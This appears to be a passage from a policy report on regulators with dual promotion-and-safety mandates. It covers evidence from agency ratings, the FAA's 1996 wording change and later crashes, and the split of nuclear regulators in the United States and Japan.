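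A safety goal can also draw effort away from promotion. After a crash, politicians and the press pay close attention to safety, at least for a while. Critics have long argued that drug regulators are too cautious, because the public blames them for approving a harmful drug but rarely notices patients who died waiting for a good one. In the multitask model, a large enough reward for safety would crowd out promotion. Carrigan writes that neglect of regulation is "not a foregone conclusion" in agencies with several missions, because political and public pressure can push either way.

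### Careers and unclear missions

A second mission may also reduce how much officials work overall. *The economics of career concerns, part II* (Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole, 1999) studies officials who work hard to build a reputation that helps their careers. Outsiders cannot observe talent directly, so they infer it from results. The paper finds that having several missions weakens officials' incentives, especially if outsiders aren't sure which missions the agency is pursuing.

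As a simplified example, suppose talent and luck account equally for the differences in officials' results. If one official's results are 10 points above average, outsiders will credit half of that, 5 points, to talent. Now suppose officials also divide their time differently between promotion and safety, outsiders can't see how, and these differences add as much variation to results as talent and luck together. Outsiders will then credit only a quarter of the 10 points, 2.5 points, to talent. Extra work now does half as much for the official's reputation, so the official has less reason to do it.

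Specialization strengthens incentives in this model. An inspector who works only on safety can't excuse a poor record by claiming to have been busy with other work, and gets more credit for a good one. Professional standards can also help by giving an agency a sense of mission. An engineer who wants the respect of other safety engineers has a reason to care about crashes regardless of what Congress rewards. Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole also conclude that agencies with several missions receive less autonomy. Tucker similarly recommends less autonomy for agencies with unranked goals, but out of concern for democratic legitimacy rather than how hard officials work.

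### Advocates for each side

Dual mandates may also discourage officials from looking for evidence. In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) analyze why an organization might give opposing causes to different people instead of asking one neutral person to investigate both.

An office might advise on whether to loosen, keep or tighten a maintenance rule. Evidence that the rule wastes money supports loosening it, and evidence that it misses dangerous faults supports tightening it. If the office finds both, they cancel out and the rule stays as it is, as it would if the office had found nothing. Its superiors see only the final decision, so they cannot tell whether the office investigated thoroughly or did little work.

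Suppose a search for evidence of waste and a search for evidence of danger each have a 50 percent chance of success. If superiors reward the office for changing rules, looking only for waste gives it a 50 percent chance of the reward. Looking for danger as well adds work but leaves that chance at 50 percent, because the office then has a 25 percent chance of finding only waste and a 25 percent chance of finding only danger. If superiors instead reward the office for keeping rules, it does best by not looking for either.

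Two offices with opposite interests would both have a reason to search. One earns a reward if the agency loosens the rule, and the other earns one if the agency tightens it. When both search, each has a 25 percent chance of winning, and an office that doesn't search has none.

Advocates have an incentive to hide evidence that hurts their side, so a system of advocates needs someone neutral to hear both sides and decide. A safety regulator usually makes the final decision itself, so it is more like a judge than an advocate. The model is therefore a better argument for separate promotion and safety staffs under one board or minister than for separate agencies.

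### Evidence from agency ratings

These models explain how a second mission could hurt an agency's work but not how often it does. To find out, Carrigan used ratings that the White House budget office gave to nearly every federal program between 2002 and 2008, based on a questionnaire called the Program Assessment Rating Tool. Part of each rating measured how well a program had met its goals, on a scale from 0 to 100. Carrigan averaged these scores, weighted by funding, to get one score for each of 144 agencies, which together ran 1,062 programs. In the table, mixed agencies are those that ran both regulatory and non-regulatory programs.

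| Type of agency | Number of agencies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Only regulatory programs | 11 | 63.3 |
| Only non-regulatory programs | 95 | 56.2 |
| Mixed | 38 | 47.9 |

The mixed agencies scored about 9 points lower than the others. The gap was 9.5 points after Carrigan adjusted for agencies' funding and political leanings, and also between agencies in the same department. That is about 20 percent of the average mixed agency's score. The 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from about 2 to 17 points, so the gap is probably real but could be small.

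In mixed agencies, regulatory programs and other programs did about equally badly, with average scores of 49.0 and 48.2. If promotion simply drew effort away from safety, we would expect the regulatory programs to do worse. The result fits the career model, in which officials work less hard at everything, better than it fits the multitask example. It doesn't rule out the multitask explanation, though, because many non-regulatory programs have nothing to do with promotion, and agencies that neglect regulation may be balanced in the average by others that neglect their remaining work.

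Confusion among staff seems to explain only a little of the gap. In federal employee surveys from 2006 and 2008, an average of 29 percent of staff in mixed agencies gave the most positive answer when asked whether they could see how their jobs served the agency's aims, compared with 32 percent elsewhere. Accounting for these answers reduced the gap from 9.5 points to 8.2. But when Carrigan compared agencies within the same department, accounting for the answers barely changed the gap, which stayed at 9.5. Carrigan attributes the rest of the gap to internal divisions that get in the way of collaboration. The statistical analysis did not measure coordination, so this explanation rests on other evidence, mainly a case study of the offshore oil regulator.

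It is also unclear whether regulation is unusually hard to combine with other work. Carrigan ran the same test on six other kinds of program. He found a statistically significant penalty, of about 11 points, for combining other programs with only one of the six, services that federal employees provide directly. The estimated penalties for block grants and for loans were 7 to 8 points, not much smaller than the one for regulators, but they were too imprecise to rule out no effect.

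The ratings have problems. A review from the Cato Institute noted that the executive branch was grading its own programs. Agencies with more conservative leanings got higher scores from George W. Bush's budget office. A difference in leanings about as large as that between the Labor Department and the more conservative Interior Department came with an 11-point higher score, which is more than the penalty for mixing missions. Carrigan adjusted for political leanings, but the measure often covered a whole department, not individual agencies. The GAO, which audits the government for Congress, reported in *Performance Budgeting* that the ratings required judgment and suffered from limited data, and that subjective terms in the questionnaire led to inconsistent answers.

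Random mistakes in the ratings would make a gap harder to detect but wouldn't create one. A false gap could appear if the raters scored mixed agencies more harshly, perhaps because complicated agencies had more trouble documenting their success. Carrigan thinks this is unlikely because the raters assessed programs one at a time and usually had no reason to consider what else an agency did.

The ratings also can't show what happened when an agency gained or lost a mission, because the budget office did not rate every program each year. Carrigan points out that if politicians had already broken up the worst mixed agencies, the remaining ones would make mixed agencies look better than they are, so the true penalty could be larger than 9.5 points.

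### Helping and restraining the same companies

Carrigan's 2017 book includes these statistics but disputes the popular view that combined missions caused the most famous regulatory failures of the period, including the financial crisis, the Gulf oil spill and the Fukushima nuclear disaster. The statistics are compatible with this argument, because an average difference between groups is weak evidence about any one agency. If the scores follow bell curves, a randomly chosen mixed agency would outscore a randomly chosen agency of another type about 37 percent of the time.

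The book also defends combining some missions despite the lower average performance. In *Clarity or collaboration* (2017), Carrigan turns this argument into a formal model and finds that competing missions cause harm, but that separating them can be worse when the underlying tasks require coordination. For instance, an agency that examines oil companies' drilling plans may need the same geological data to lease more seabed and to prevent spills.

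Carrigan (2018), in *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance*, finds that federal agencies with more programs perform worse, largely because they are more likely to have to support and restrain the same people or companies. Staff in such agencies are less certain about priorities, which helps explain their weaker performance.

The Social Security Administration, which pays retirement pensions, had no industry to promote, but it faced this problem when it began evaluating disability claims. Its employees had seen themselves as advocates for the people they served, and now they had to both help claimants and refuse some of them. Carrigan cites research by Martha Derthick, who found that the new task nearly tore a well-run agency apart.

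The book and the article agree that agencies with several missions tend to perform worse, and that uncertainty among staff is part of the reason. They differ mainly in that the book stresses the benefits of keeping tasks together, while the article identifies the kind of combination most likely to do damage. A dual mandate is a clear example, since the agency has to help and restrain the same industry. The article is therefore stronger evidence against dual mandates than the book, though neither measures accidents.

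Carrigan recommends concentrating reforms on agencies whose programs push them to treat the same target in opposite ways. By that standard, an agency that both inspects and promotes airlines needs reform more urgently than one that inspects airlines and promotes farm exports. The article doesn't conclude that legislators should always separate an agency's missions, and ranking the goals or dividing the staff has drawbacks too.

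## The Federal Aviation Administration before and after 1996

Congress gave the FAA a dual mandate in 1958, announced in 1996 that it was eliminating that mandate, and left most of the agency otherwise unchanged. This makes the FAA one of the better tests of how much such a mandate matters. If the mandate was a major cause of the agency's failures, the failures after 1996 should differ from those before.

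### What promotion meant

The *Federal Aviation Act of 1958* listed five matters that the agency's administrator had to treat as being in the public interest. One was regulating air commerce so as "to best promote its development and safety." Another was "the promotion, encouragement, and development of civil aeronautics." The rest concerned control of the airspace, research on navigation, and a common air traffic system for civil and military planes. Congress did not rank the five. Another section directed the administrator to "encourage and foster" aviation in the United States and abroad.

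In practice, the duty involved less favoritism toward particular airlines than these words suggest. A separate body, the Civil Aeronautics Board, regulated routes and fares. The new agency was to distribute information about aviation, study how the industry might grow, and plan airports and airways. It could also buy experimental aircraft and develop better ones. Until 2003, the law still allowed the transportation secretary to "develop and construct a civil supersonic aircraft."

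The 1958 act also let the administrator delegate some official duties to private persons. The practice of having a manufacturer's own employees check its aircraft for the government has roots as old as the promotional mandate, and Congress left it in place in 1996.

### The fire on Flight 592

In May 1996, a ValuJet plane crashed about ten minutes after takeoff because of a fire in its forward cargo hold. The fire started in a shipment of chemical oxygen generators, canisters that supply passengers' emergency masks through a reaction that gives off great heat. AVweb's *Close-Up* reports that mechanics at SabreTech, a maintenance contractor, did not fit the safety caps that keep unused generators from going off, and that a stock clerk labeled the generators "empty" without understanding the danger. Workers then loaded them onto the plane.

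The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and recommends rules but cannot impose them. Its chairman, Jim Hall, described the wreckage at a hearing that June (U.S. House of Representatives, *Aviation Safety*, 1996). The hold had carried perhaps more than 100 generators packed in cardboard and at least three tires, and the fire had been hot enough to melt floor beams.

The crew could not put out the fire because the hold had no suppression system. The FAA did not require one, as the NTSB noted in a letter recommending new rules. Hall said there had been a warning eight years earlier, when a similar plane landed in Nashville with a fire in its hold. That crew knew about the fire only because the cabin staff reported that the floor was hot and soft. The NTSB then asked the FAA to require detectors and extinguishing systems, but the agency decided that the benefits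 did not justify the cost. The NTSB's *In-Flight Fire and Impact with Terrain* (1997) listed the lack of this requirement among the probable causes of the ValuJet crash, along with SabreTech's handling of the generators and ValuJet's failure to supervise its contractor. The FAA issued the rule in 1998.

Richard Kessler, whose wife died on Flight 592, told senators he had heard that smoke detectors would cost a penny or two per ticket. If he was right, detectors would have cost at most about $11 million a year, based on the 545 million passengers of 1995. At $2.7 million per life, roughly the value the Transportation Department used at the time, that would have been worth paying to save four lives a year, or to prevent one crash like Flight 592 every 27 years. Kessler also wanted fire extinguishers but gave no price for them, and the FAA's own estimate for detectors and extinguishing systems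 together was much higher. A regulator with no promotional duty would have had to make the same kind of calculation, so the decision on its own is weak evidence that promotion hindered safety regulation.

### What the FAA knew and what it told the public

Signs of trouble at ValuJet predated the February 1996 review that raised the question of recertification. Senator William Cohen, who had investigated the FAA's inspection program, told the House hearing that the government held reports on the airline going back to October 1994. In September 1994, an inspector had found that one ValuJet plane made 148 flights while unfit to fly. The Defense Department inspected the airline in August 1995, and the FAA inspected it the next month. After four safety incidents in January and February 1996, the FAA began a 120-day special review, FlightGlobal reported.

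Three days after the crash, FAA administrator David Hinson assured a Senate committee that any airline the agency called safe was safe. "There is no grey area," he said, according to FlightGlobal. The next day he ordered a 30-day investigation of ValuJet. Representative Bud Shuster, who chaired the House transportation committee, said that on June 11 Hinson was still calling the airline safe. The FAA grounded it six days later, after some 2,000 inspections in a month. The Independent reported that the inspections had raised doubts about whether several planes were airworthy and had found "multiple shortcomings" in the airline's control of its contractors.

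At least 13 of the 34 incidents the FAA cited in the grounding order had happened before the crash. Hinson and Transportation Secretary Federico Peña said they had relied on the information they had at the time, which may be true. Representative James Oberstar said the memo suggesting recertification "sat on a desk" and never reached Hinson or Anthony Broderick, the official in charge of regulation and certification. Cohen concluded that Hinson and Peña had either misled the public by accident or been misled by subordinates.

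Shuster suspected that the grounding was politically motivated because it followed a White House meeting. Lopez reported that Hinson replied he had made the decision before that meeting.

### The inspector general's case

Mary Schiavo, the Transportation Department's inspector general, was the most prominent critic. In the May 20 issue of Newsweek, she wrote that she had avoided flying on ValuJet. Government Executive's *In Wake of ValuJet Crash, More Turbulence* (1996) noted that inspectors general traditionally avoided such publicity.

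Schiavo told the House that a safety agency could not also be responsible for promoting aviation. Her best evidence came from an earlier dispute over "bogus parts," meaning aircraft parts without proper approval. In 1991 or 1992, she testified, the head of the FAA wrote a letter asking for an end to her office's investigations of such parts because "we have got to promote aviation." A letter that gives the promotional duty as the reason for stopping a safety investigation is close to direct proof that the duty affected decisions. But Schiavo was paraphrasing a letter about her own office's work, and it came from a different administrator and concerned a different problem from ValuJet.

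Schiavo also blamed a "culture of unaccountability" and said critics called the FAA "The Tombstone Agency" because it waited for people to die before changing its rules. The NTSB had named the FAA as a cause or contributing factor in 241 accidents between 1983 and 1995. She doubted that more inspectors would have helped, since the FAA had carried out almost 5,000 inspections of ValuJet before the crash.

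Cohen's examples suggest that the quality of those inspections was a problem. One inspector who had spent two decades with small private aircraft was sent to inspect large jets and did not know how to open the door. Another was trained on an aircraft two years after the airline that flew it had gone out of business. The FAA had no minimum list of items for inspectors to check. Local staff inspected a Florida airline more than 500 times in a year but did not discover how serious its violations were until an informant came forward.

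Promotion may have encouraged the reassuring statements, but poor training and a memo that had no effect explain more of the delay. Schiavo herself thought that deleting promotion from the law would be only "a simple word fix" unless the agency's culture and judgment changed too. Cohen agreed about the culture, but he also called the dual mission an "inevitable conflict of interest" and asked why the aviation industry could not promote itself.

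### The words Congress changed

Peña proposed removing promotion from the FAA's charter the day after the grounding. Shuster called the idea "a red herring," saying the law had made safety the agency's prime mission for 40 years. He overstated his case, since the 1958 list put development and safety side by side. By 1996 the law called safety the highest priority in the list that guided the transportation secretary's economic regulation of airlines, but not in the list for the FAA's safety work.

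Congress changed the second list that October, in section 401 of the U.S. Congress's *Federal Aviation Reauthorization Act of 1996* (1996).

| Subject | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Top priority | None stated | "assigning, maintaining, and enhancing safety and security as the highest priorities in air commerce" |
| How to regulate air commerce | In the way that "best promotes its development and safety" | In the way that "best promotes safety" |
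| Civil aeronautics | "promoting, encouraging, and developing" it | "encouraging and developing" it, "including new aviation technology" |
| What the FAA must encourage | The development of "civil aeronautics and air commerce" | The development of "civil aeronautics and safety of air commerce" |

Congress titled the section "Elimination of dual mandate," though the text did not fully eliminate the dual mandate. The FAA no longer had to promote civil aeronautics, but it still had to encourage and develop it, and the section added new technology to that duty.

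The new ranking is also loose. The administrator must "consider" safety as the highest priority, among other matters. Congress set no acceptable level of risk and did not say how much a safety improvement may cost. Tucker's version of ranking requires a measurable standard for the top goal, so Congress and the FAA would have had to be much more specific.

### Whether Congress meant the FAA to change

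The House and Senate had passed different versions, and their negotiators explained the compromise in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Federal Aviation Authorization Act of 1996* (1996). The House wanted to strike the promotional language from both relevant sections of the law, while the Senate wanted to add safety to the FAA's duty to encourage aviation. The negotiators took the House's changes to one section and the Senate's milder change to the other.

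They wrote that the provision was meant to address "any public perceptions that might exist" of a conflict between promotion and safety, and that they did not intend it "to require any changes in the FAA's current organization or functions." They also described it as a clarification of the FAA's priorities, which implies that safety already came first.

Senator Ron Wyden, who sponsored the Senate's change, had a more ambitious view of it. In the Congressional Record's *Federal Aviation Administration Reauthorization* (1996), he gave the example of an official who believes better flight data recorders would greatly improve safety but be very expensive. Under the dual mandate, the official had to weigh the benefit against the cost to the industry. Wyden found that kind of cost-benefit analysis unacceptable and said the amendment would make safety "paramount."

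Other senators saw the bill differently. Ted Stevens opened the day's debate by praising Hinson for an FAA that "wants and understands growth in the industry," according to the Congressional Record's *Federal Aviation Administration--Reauthorization Conference Report* (1996). He thought the most important part of the bill was its help for crash victims' families. Senators also argued over a clause, unrelated to the FAA's mission, on the labor rights of employees at express carriers such as FedEx.

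The negotiators' explanation is better evidence of what Congress intended than one sponsor's speech, because it accompanied the text on which both chambers voted. Some members wanted the FAA to weigh costs differently, but the official account was that its work would go on as before. If the agency's behavior did not change after 1996, that is a weak argument against removing dual mandates, because Congress had hardly tried to remove the FAA's.

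### Promotion in the law today

Promotional duties have since grown in Title 49 of the U.S. Code, which contains the country's transportation laws. The 1996 wording for the FAA is still in force. The transportation secretary, to whom the FAA's head reports, must consider promoting "a viable, privately-owned United States air transport industry" when regulating the business side of aviation. The secretary must also consider how to help airlines increase their profits on foreign routes. The split between safety and promotion is thus incomplete above the agency, as it was in Japan's nuclear ministry before Fukushima.

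The heading of the statutory section on the FAA's duty to encourage aviation still begins with "Promotion," and Congress has added to the section several times. A 2003 amendment requires the administrator to encourage projects that expand congested airports. In October 2018, Congress told the secretary to "facilitate and vigorously defend approvals of United States aerospace products and services abroad." Amendments in 2024 require the FAA to seek access to foreign markets for American manufacturers and to plan how it can help the industry export new technology.

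Many of the additions also serve safety. The FAA has to help foreign regulators improve their oversight, share safety data and train pilots not to depend too much on automation. But an agency whose approvals help sell aircraft abroad has a reason to protect the reputation of those approvals, and a foreign regulator creates a trade problem by questioning one of them.

### Southwest Airlines

The first major test of the reworded mandate came in Dallas. In March 2007, Southwest Airlines told the FAA that it had missed required inspections for cracks in the fuselages of 46 Boeing 737s. The planes had made almost 60,000 flights since the inspections came due. An FAA supervisor let the airline keep flying them, and they made another 1,451 flights before Southwest finished the inspections, which found cracks in six of the planes.

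Two FAA inspectors, Charalambe Boutris and Douglas Peters, told Congress in April 2008 that managers had ignored their warnings about Southwest Airlines. The Transportation Department's inspector general concluded that the local FAA office had an overly collaborative relationship with the airline. Southwest's manager for regulatory compliance was a former FAA inspector who had worked under a supervisor in that office.

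Inspectors had noticed the problem and their own managers blocked them, so a shortage of inspectors does not explain this case. The relationship between the supervisor and the airline looks like regulatory capture, at least of one office. Carpenter and Moss would want proof that Southwest deliberately brought this about, which a friendship between former colleagues does not provide.

The FAA also started a program in 2003 that treated airlines as "customers" and let them appeal inspectors' decisions to higher officials. So the agency adopted a helpful attitude toward airlines after Congress struck the word "promoting," without needing a statute to justify it. It dropped the "customer" label in 2009. In 2012, Congress barred airlines from using a former inspector to represent them before the FAA until two years after the inspector had last overseen them.

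### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people. On both flights, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Boeing had made the software more powerful during development, and key FAA engineers did not fully understand the change when the agency certified the plane in 2017.

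Boeing employees did much of the certification work on the FAA's behalf. The inspector general found that by late 2016 the agency had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans to them. A few dozen FAA staff oversaw about 1,500 of these employees, who depended on Boeing for their pay and promotion. In 2020, after an investigation, the House transportation committee blamed Boeing's faulty assumptions, pressure to compete with Airbus, concealment of information and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA." Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the agency about MCAS.

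The best explanation for how the FAA missed the danger is that it outsourced the checks, and Boeing's deception is a close second. The FAA's limited expertise made both problems worse, because staff who do not follow a design closely have trouble noticing what a company leaves out. The committee also found that FAA managers had sometimes sided with Boeing against the agency's own specialists, for instance over how to protect the plane's rudder cables from engine debris. These cases fit regulatory capture better than a staff shortage.

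The role of promotion is harder to judge. No one has shown that FAA officials approved MCAS because of their legal duty to encourage aviation. But Congress was pressing the agency to help manufacturers. The law that added the duty to defend American products abroad took effect on October 5, 2018, 24 days before the first crash. It also pushed the FAA to lift limits on what company employees could approve when the risk was low or moderate. Legislators can evidently promote an industry by directing how an agency regulates it, regardless of the agency's stated mission.

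After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal accidents over the fleet's lifetime if nothing changed. The agency issued a warning to pilots and let the planes fly while Boeing worked on a fix. It grounded them only after the second crash, when most other countries had already done so. The FAA had the information and made the decision itself, so outsourced checks cannot be the whole explanation. The agency may have been confident that pilots would handle the problem, or reluctant to ground the country's most important aircraft export.

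Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to disclose information about systems like MCAS. The FAA must approve each company employee who acts on its behalf, and it cannot delegate checks of certain critical features to a manufacturer until it has tested the assumptions about how pilots will react. Companies may not interfere with these employees' work. Congress did not change the 1996 list of priorities, which suggests that it no longer saw the wording of the mission as the main problem.

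### Findings from 2024 to 2026

In January 2024, a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight because Boeing workers had not put back four bolts. No one died. The NTSB concluded in June 2025 that Boeing had failed to train and supervise its workers properly, and that the FAA's inspections and audits had not dealt with repeated problems in Boeing's records of removed parts. The inspector general had reported in October 2024 that the FAA's methods for finding and resolving production problems at Boeing were ineffective. These findings point to weak oversight by FAA staff. Neither investigation treated the remaining promotional language as a cause.

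A different conflict became clear in January 2025, when an Army helicopter struck a regional jet near Reagan National Airport and 67 people died. The NTSB found that FAA records from October 2021 to December 2024 contained more than 15,000 cases of a helicopter and an airliner coming close to each other near the airport. In January 2026, the NTSB concluded that the FAA had helped cause the crash by placing a helicopter route close to a runway's approach path and by failing to review the route and act on warnings.

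The FAA designs those routes and employs the controllers, so it was supervising itself. Favoring an airline or trusting a manufacturer too much could not explain the failure. Of the FAA's failures, this one most resembles what could go wrong in an AGI authority, which would also have to look for danger in its own operations.

### What accident rates can show

Flying became much safer after 1996. A regional airliner crashed near Buffalo in February 2009, killing 50 people. American passenger airlines did not have another major crash for almost 16 years, until the one near Reagan National, though accidents in 2018 and 2019 each killed one passenger.

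But flying had become much safer under the dual mandate. Hall told the 1996 hearing that the fatal accident rate had fallen by almost 75 percent since 1967, while the number of passengers had grown fivefold. A fall of 75 percent in 28 years means the rate halved about every 14 years. If that trend had continued, the rate would have halved again by 2009 with no change in the law.

Other things changed at the same time. Airlines installed better equipment to warn pilots of terrain and nearby aircraft. The 1996 act also protected safety information that companies volunteered to the FAA and ordered the agency to build a computer system to direct inspectors toward the greatest risks. Either measure could have prevented accidents regardless of the new mission wording. The change also applied to every American airline at once, which leaves no comparison group. Foreign airlines are a poor substitute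 because they fly many of the same aircraft and often copy American rules.

Crashes are also so rare that a single one, such as Flight 592, can change a year's death toll from zero to more than a hundred. Safety improved over a long period under the dual mandate, but the statistics can't show whether it would have improved faster without one.

### The commercial space office

The FAA still has an openly promotional mandate in one field, private space launches. The Commercial Space Launch Act of 1984 requires the transportation secretary to "encourage, facilitate, and promote" these launches and to license them in a way that protects public safety, property and national security. The office that does this work moved into the FAA in 1995. The Senate's version of the 1996 aviation bill had a title amending the space launch law, but the negotiators dropped it.

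| | Aviation | Commercial space |
|---|---|---|
| Duty toward the industry | Encourage and develop civil aeronautics | Encourage, facilitate and promote private launches |
| Stated priority | Safety and security are highest | No similar ranking of safety over promotion |
| Protection of people on board | Detailed safety rules | Congress has barred most such rules until 2028 |

Congress restricted the rules for people on board because it decided that space travelers could accept the risk themselves, provided they are warned and consent in writing. People on the ground have given no such consent. Congress also wanted companies to gain experience before the FAA set standards.

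In 2006, the GAO examined the space office's two roles and found no evidence that promotional work, such as sponsoring an industry conference and publishing market studies, had interfered with safety regulation. But it warned that conflicts could arise as the industry grew.

Eight years later, Virgin Galactic's SpaceShipTwo broke apart over California during a test flight, killing the copilot, who had unlocked part of the tail too early. The NTSB found that its builder, Scaled Composites, had not protected the vehicle against such a mistake. It also found that pressure to decide on permits within 120 days and poor communication between the FAA's and Scaled's technical staff had interfered with the FAA's review. Congress had set the limit to keep companies from waiting too long. Such a deadline can favor the industry as much as a promotional duty does, and deleting the word "promote" from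 the law would not have removed the deadline.

Pressure to approve launches has since increased. In August 2025, President Trump ordered the transportation secretary to loosen launch rules and speed up or eliminate environmental reviews so that companies could launch more often. The FAA's space office exercises powers that belong to the secretary, so it could resist such an order less easily than an independent agency could.

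## Nuclear and offshore oil agencies that were split

Congress reworded the FAA's mission but left its staff and powers in place. Governments went further with nuclear power and offshore oil. The United States gave nuclear safety to a separate agency in 1975, Japan did the same in 2012, and the US Interior Department divided its offshore regulator in 2010 and 2011. Since 2024, American officials have begun to reverse some of these changes.

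### The Atomic Energy Commission

A 1946 law gave the US government a near-monopoly on nuclear technology and put the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in charge of it. By 1954, politicians feared that Britain or the Soviet Union would develop practical nuclear power first, and Congress passed a new Atomic Energy Act that opened the field to private companies. The AEC now had to "encourage widespread participation" in peaceful uses and protect the public from radiation, while still making weapons. Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, judge these functions incompatible within a single agency. They wrote as historians for the agency that inherited the AEC's regulatory work, and that agency has an interest in their conclusion, though they defend the AEC on several points.

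Electricity companies were in no hurry to build nuclear plants, which would cost more than coal plants. Participants in a 1957 industry symposium expected no quick profits for a decade. The AEC offered companies research in its national laboratories and free use of government-owned fuel for seven years. Some Democrats in Congress wanted the AEC to build six pilot plants itself. Their 1956 bill narrowly failed, so the agency needed to show that private companies were making progress. Commissioner Willard Libby had warned in 1955 that "unnecessary regulation" could kill nuclear power at birth.

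In January 1956, a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder reactor, a type that produces more fuel than it uses, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reported that there was too little information to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public. In June, with the application still under review, AEC chairman Lewis Strauss told a House committee that he planned to attend the groundbreaking on August 8.

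The AEC's own staff was more optimistic than the committee because the utilities had agreed to run tests. On August 2, the commissioners voted three to one for a conditional permit. Harold Vance, who voted for it, acknowledged that they would not ordinarily issue a permit before safety requirements had been met, but said that waiting "might delay a very important program." His statement is unusually clear evidence of a promotional goal affecting a safety decision.

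The AEC could still refuse an operating license if the tests went badly, though this is harder after a company has spent millions on a plant. The reactor began running in 1963. Three years later, a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant and some of the fuel melted, but no one was injured. The accident doesn't show who was right in 1956, because the committee had complained of missing data and had not predicted that failure.

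Congressional staff considered splitting the AEC after this dispute but decided against it, mainly because they thought a purely regulatory agency would struggle to recruit qualified people. Congress instead used the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 to require public hearings on reactor applications and publication of the advisory committee's reports on them. The act also gave the industry $500 million of government insurance per reactor. In 1961, the AEC tried to separate the two functions internally by placing its regulatory staff under a director who did not answer to the managers responsible for development.

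### The dispute over emergency cooling

A reactor's fuel stays hot after the chain reaction stops. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water drains out, an emergency system has to flood the core quickly or the fuel will melt. As companies ordered larger reactors in the 1960s, AEC experts lost confidence that the building around a reactor would contain a melted core, so safety came to depend heavily on the emergency system.

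In late 1970 and early 1971, engineers at an AEC laboratory in Idaho tested the idea on a small model. Most of the emergency water escaped through the break without reaching the core. The model differed from a real reactor in many ways, so the tests did not prove that a full-sized system would fail. But two AEC reviewers, Morris Rosen and Robert Colmar, warned that nobody could predict the systems' performance well enough to base licenses on it. A senior task force overruled them, and in June 1971 the AEC adopted interim standards that relied on computer models.

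Hearings on the standards began in January 1972 and continued, with breaks, until July 1973. Time reported that a coalition of 60 citizen groups challenged the AEC. Engineers from the agency's laboratories in Idaho and Tennessee testified that they shared some of the critics' doubts. The agency's safety advisers, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, had been less forthcoming. In a letter to the AEC's chairman, *ACRS Participation in Rule-Making Hearing* (1972), they insisted on giving the public only written consensus reports, which would have hidden any disagreements among them.

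The AEC had separated its regulators from its developers by then, but the development side still controlled safety research. Its head, Milton Shaw, gave priority to the breeder reactor. Regulators who wanted an experiment on ordinary reactors had to request money from a division that planned to spend it elsewhere. Even when an agency has separate staffs, its promotional side can still determine what the safety staff can find out.

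The dissenters won part of what they wanted in December 1973, when the AEC tightened the standards, lowering the maximum allowed temperature of the metal around the fuel in such an accident from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit. Larger tests in Idaho from 1978 onward suggested that emergency cooling worked better than the official models predicted, and regulators allowed more realistic calculations in 1988. The dissenters were right that the AEC knew too little, but the systems were probably safer than the dissenters feared.

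### The 1974 division

President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on October 11, 1974. In January 1975, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing and safety, and the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA) took over the rest of the AEC. ERDA became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977, according to Wellock and Boyle (2025) in *Atomic Fission*.

Safety was only one reason for the split. After the 1973 oil embargo, politicians wanted one agency to develop every kind of energy. The U.S. Senate committee that reported the bill wanted both to combine the government's "fragmented and uncoordinated" energy research and to upgrade nuclear regulation. Congress also gave the NRC its own research office, which addressed the weakness that the cooling dispute had exposed.

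In March 1979, part of the core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. President Carter's commission of inquiry found signs that the AEC's promotional philosophy still influenced the NRC, which had inherited many of the AEC's people and rules. It also faulted regulators for focusing on large pipe breaks. At Three Mile Island, coolant escaped through a valve that had stuck open, and operators who misread the situation turned down the emergency cooling.

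In a blog post, the NRC (2014) took a more favorable view of the split, crediting the United States with having "led the way in ensuring credible oversight" by separating the regulator from the promoter. The safety record can't confirm this, because Three Mile Island led to major changes in training and equipment, and no similar group of American reactors stayed under the old system.

### Japan and the requirement of effective separation

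Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, created in 2001, regulated reactors from inside the economy ministry, which promoted them. The conflict came mostly from the agency's position in the ministry, although the Cato Institute's review of Carrigan's book describes the agency itself as both regulating and promoting nuclear power. Officials rotated between the agency and the ministry's other offices, so a strict inspector might later work for people who wanted more reactors. The agency also sometimes promoted nuclear power directly. In 2007 it asked a power company to arrange for supporters to speak at a public meeting about using plutonium fuel, as the company disclosed in 2011.

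On March 11, 2011, an earthquake and tsunami knocked out power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. Japan's parliament appointed a commission, which called the accident man-made in its July 2012 report. The commission found that the safety agency and the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company, had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power. The company put off protective measures, and the agency did not force it to act. The agency had also learned of American precautions for keeping reactors cool after a terrorist attack but did not pass them on to power companies.

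The commission called the regulators' independence from the industry and its promoters a "mockery." It described how power companies lobbied to delay or weaken new rules, and how regulators who knew less than the companies deferred to them. This comes closer to Carpenter and Moss's definition of regulatory capture than the FAA's friendly relations with Southwest Airlines do, because the industry acted deliberately. The commission also warned that renaming institutions or replacing their staff would not be enough.

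All this happened while Japan belonged to the Convention on Nuclear Safety, whose Article 8(2) requires "appropriate steps" to ensure effective separation of regulatory and promotional functions. A regulator may still sit inside a larger ministry if its decisions are independent in practice. Countries report on their compliance about every three years and question each other's reports, but face no penalties for falling short.

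In 2007, four years before the accident, an international team reviewed Japan's system at the government's invitation. It judged the safety agency effectively independent of the ministry's energy office and suggested only that the law make this clearer. Yet the agency now looks like an obvious example of a regulator that wasn't independent. To see this, the reviewers would have needed to examine officials' careers and the companies' lobbying, which an organization chart doesn't show.

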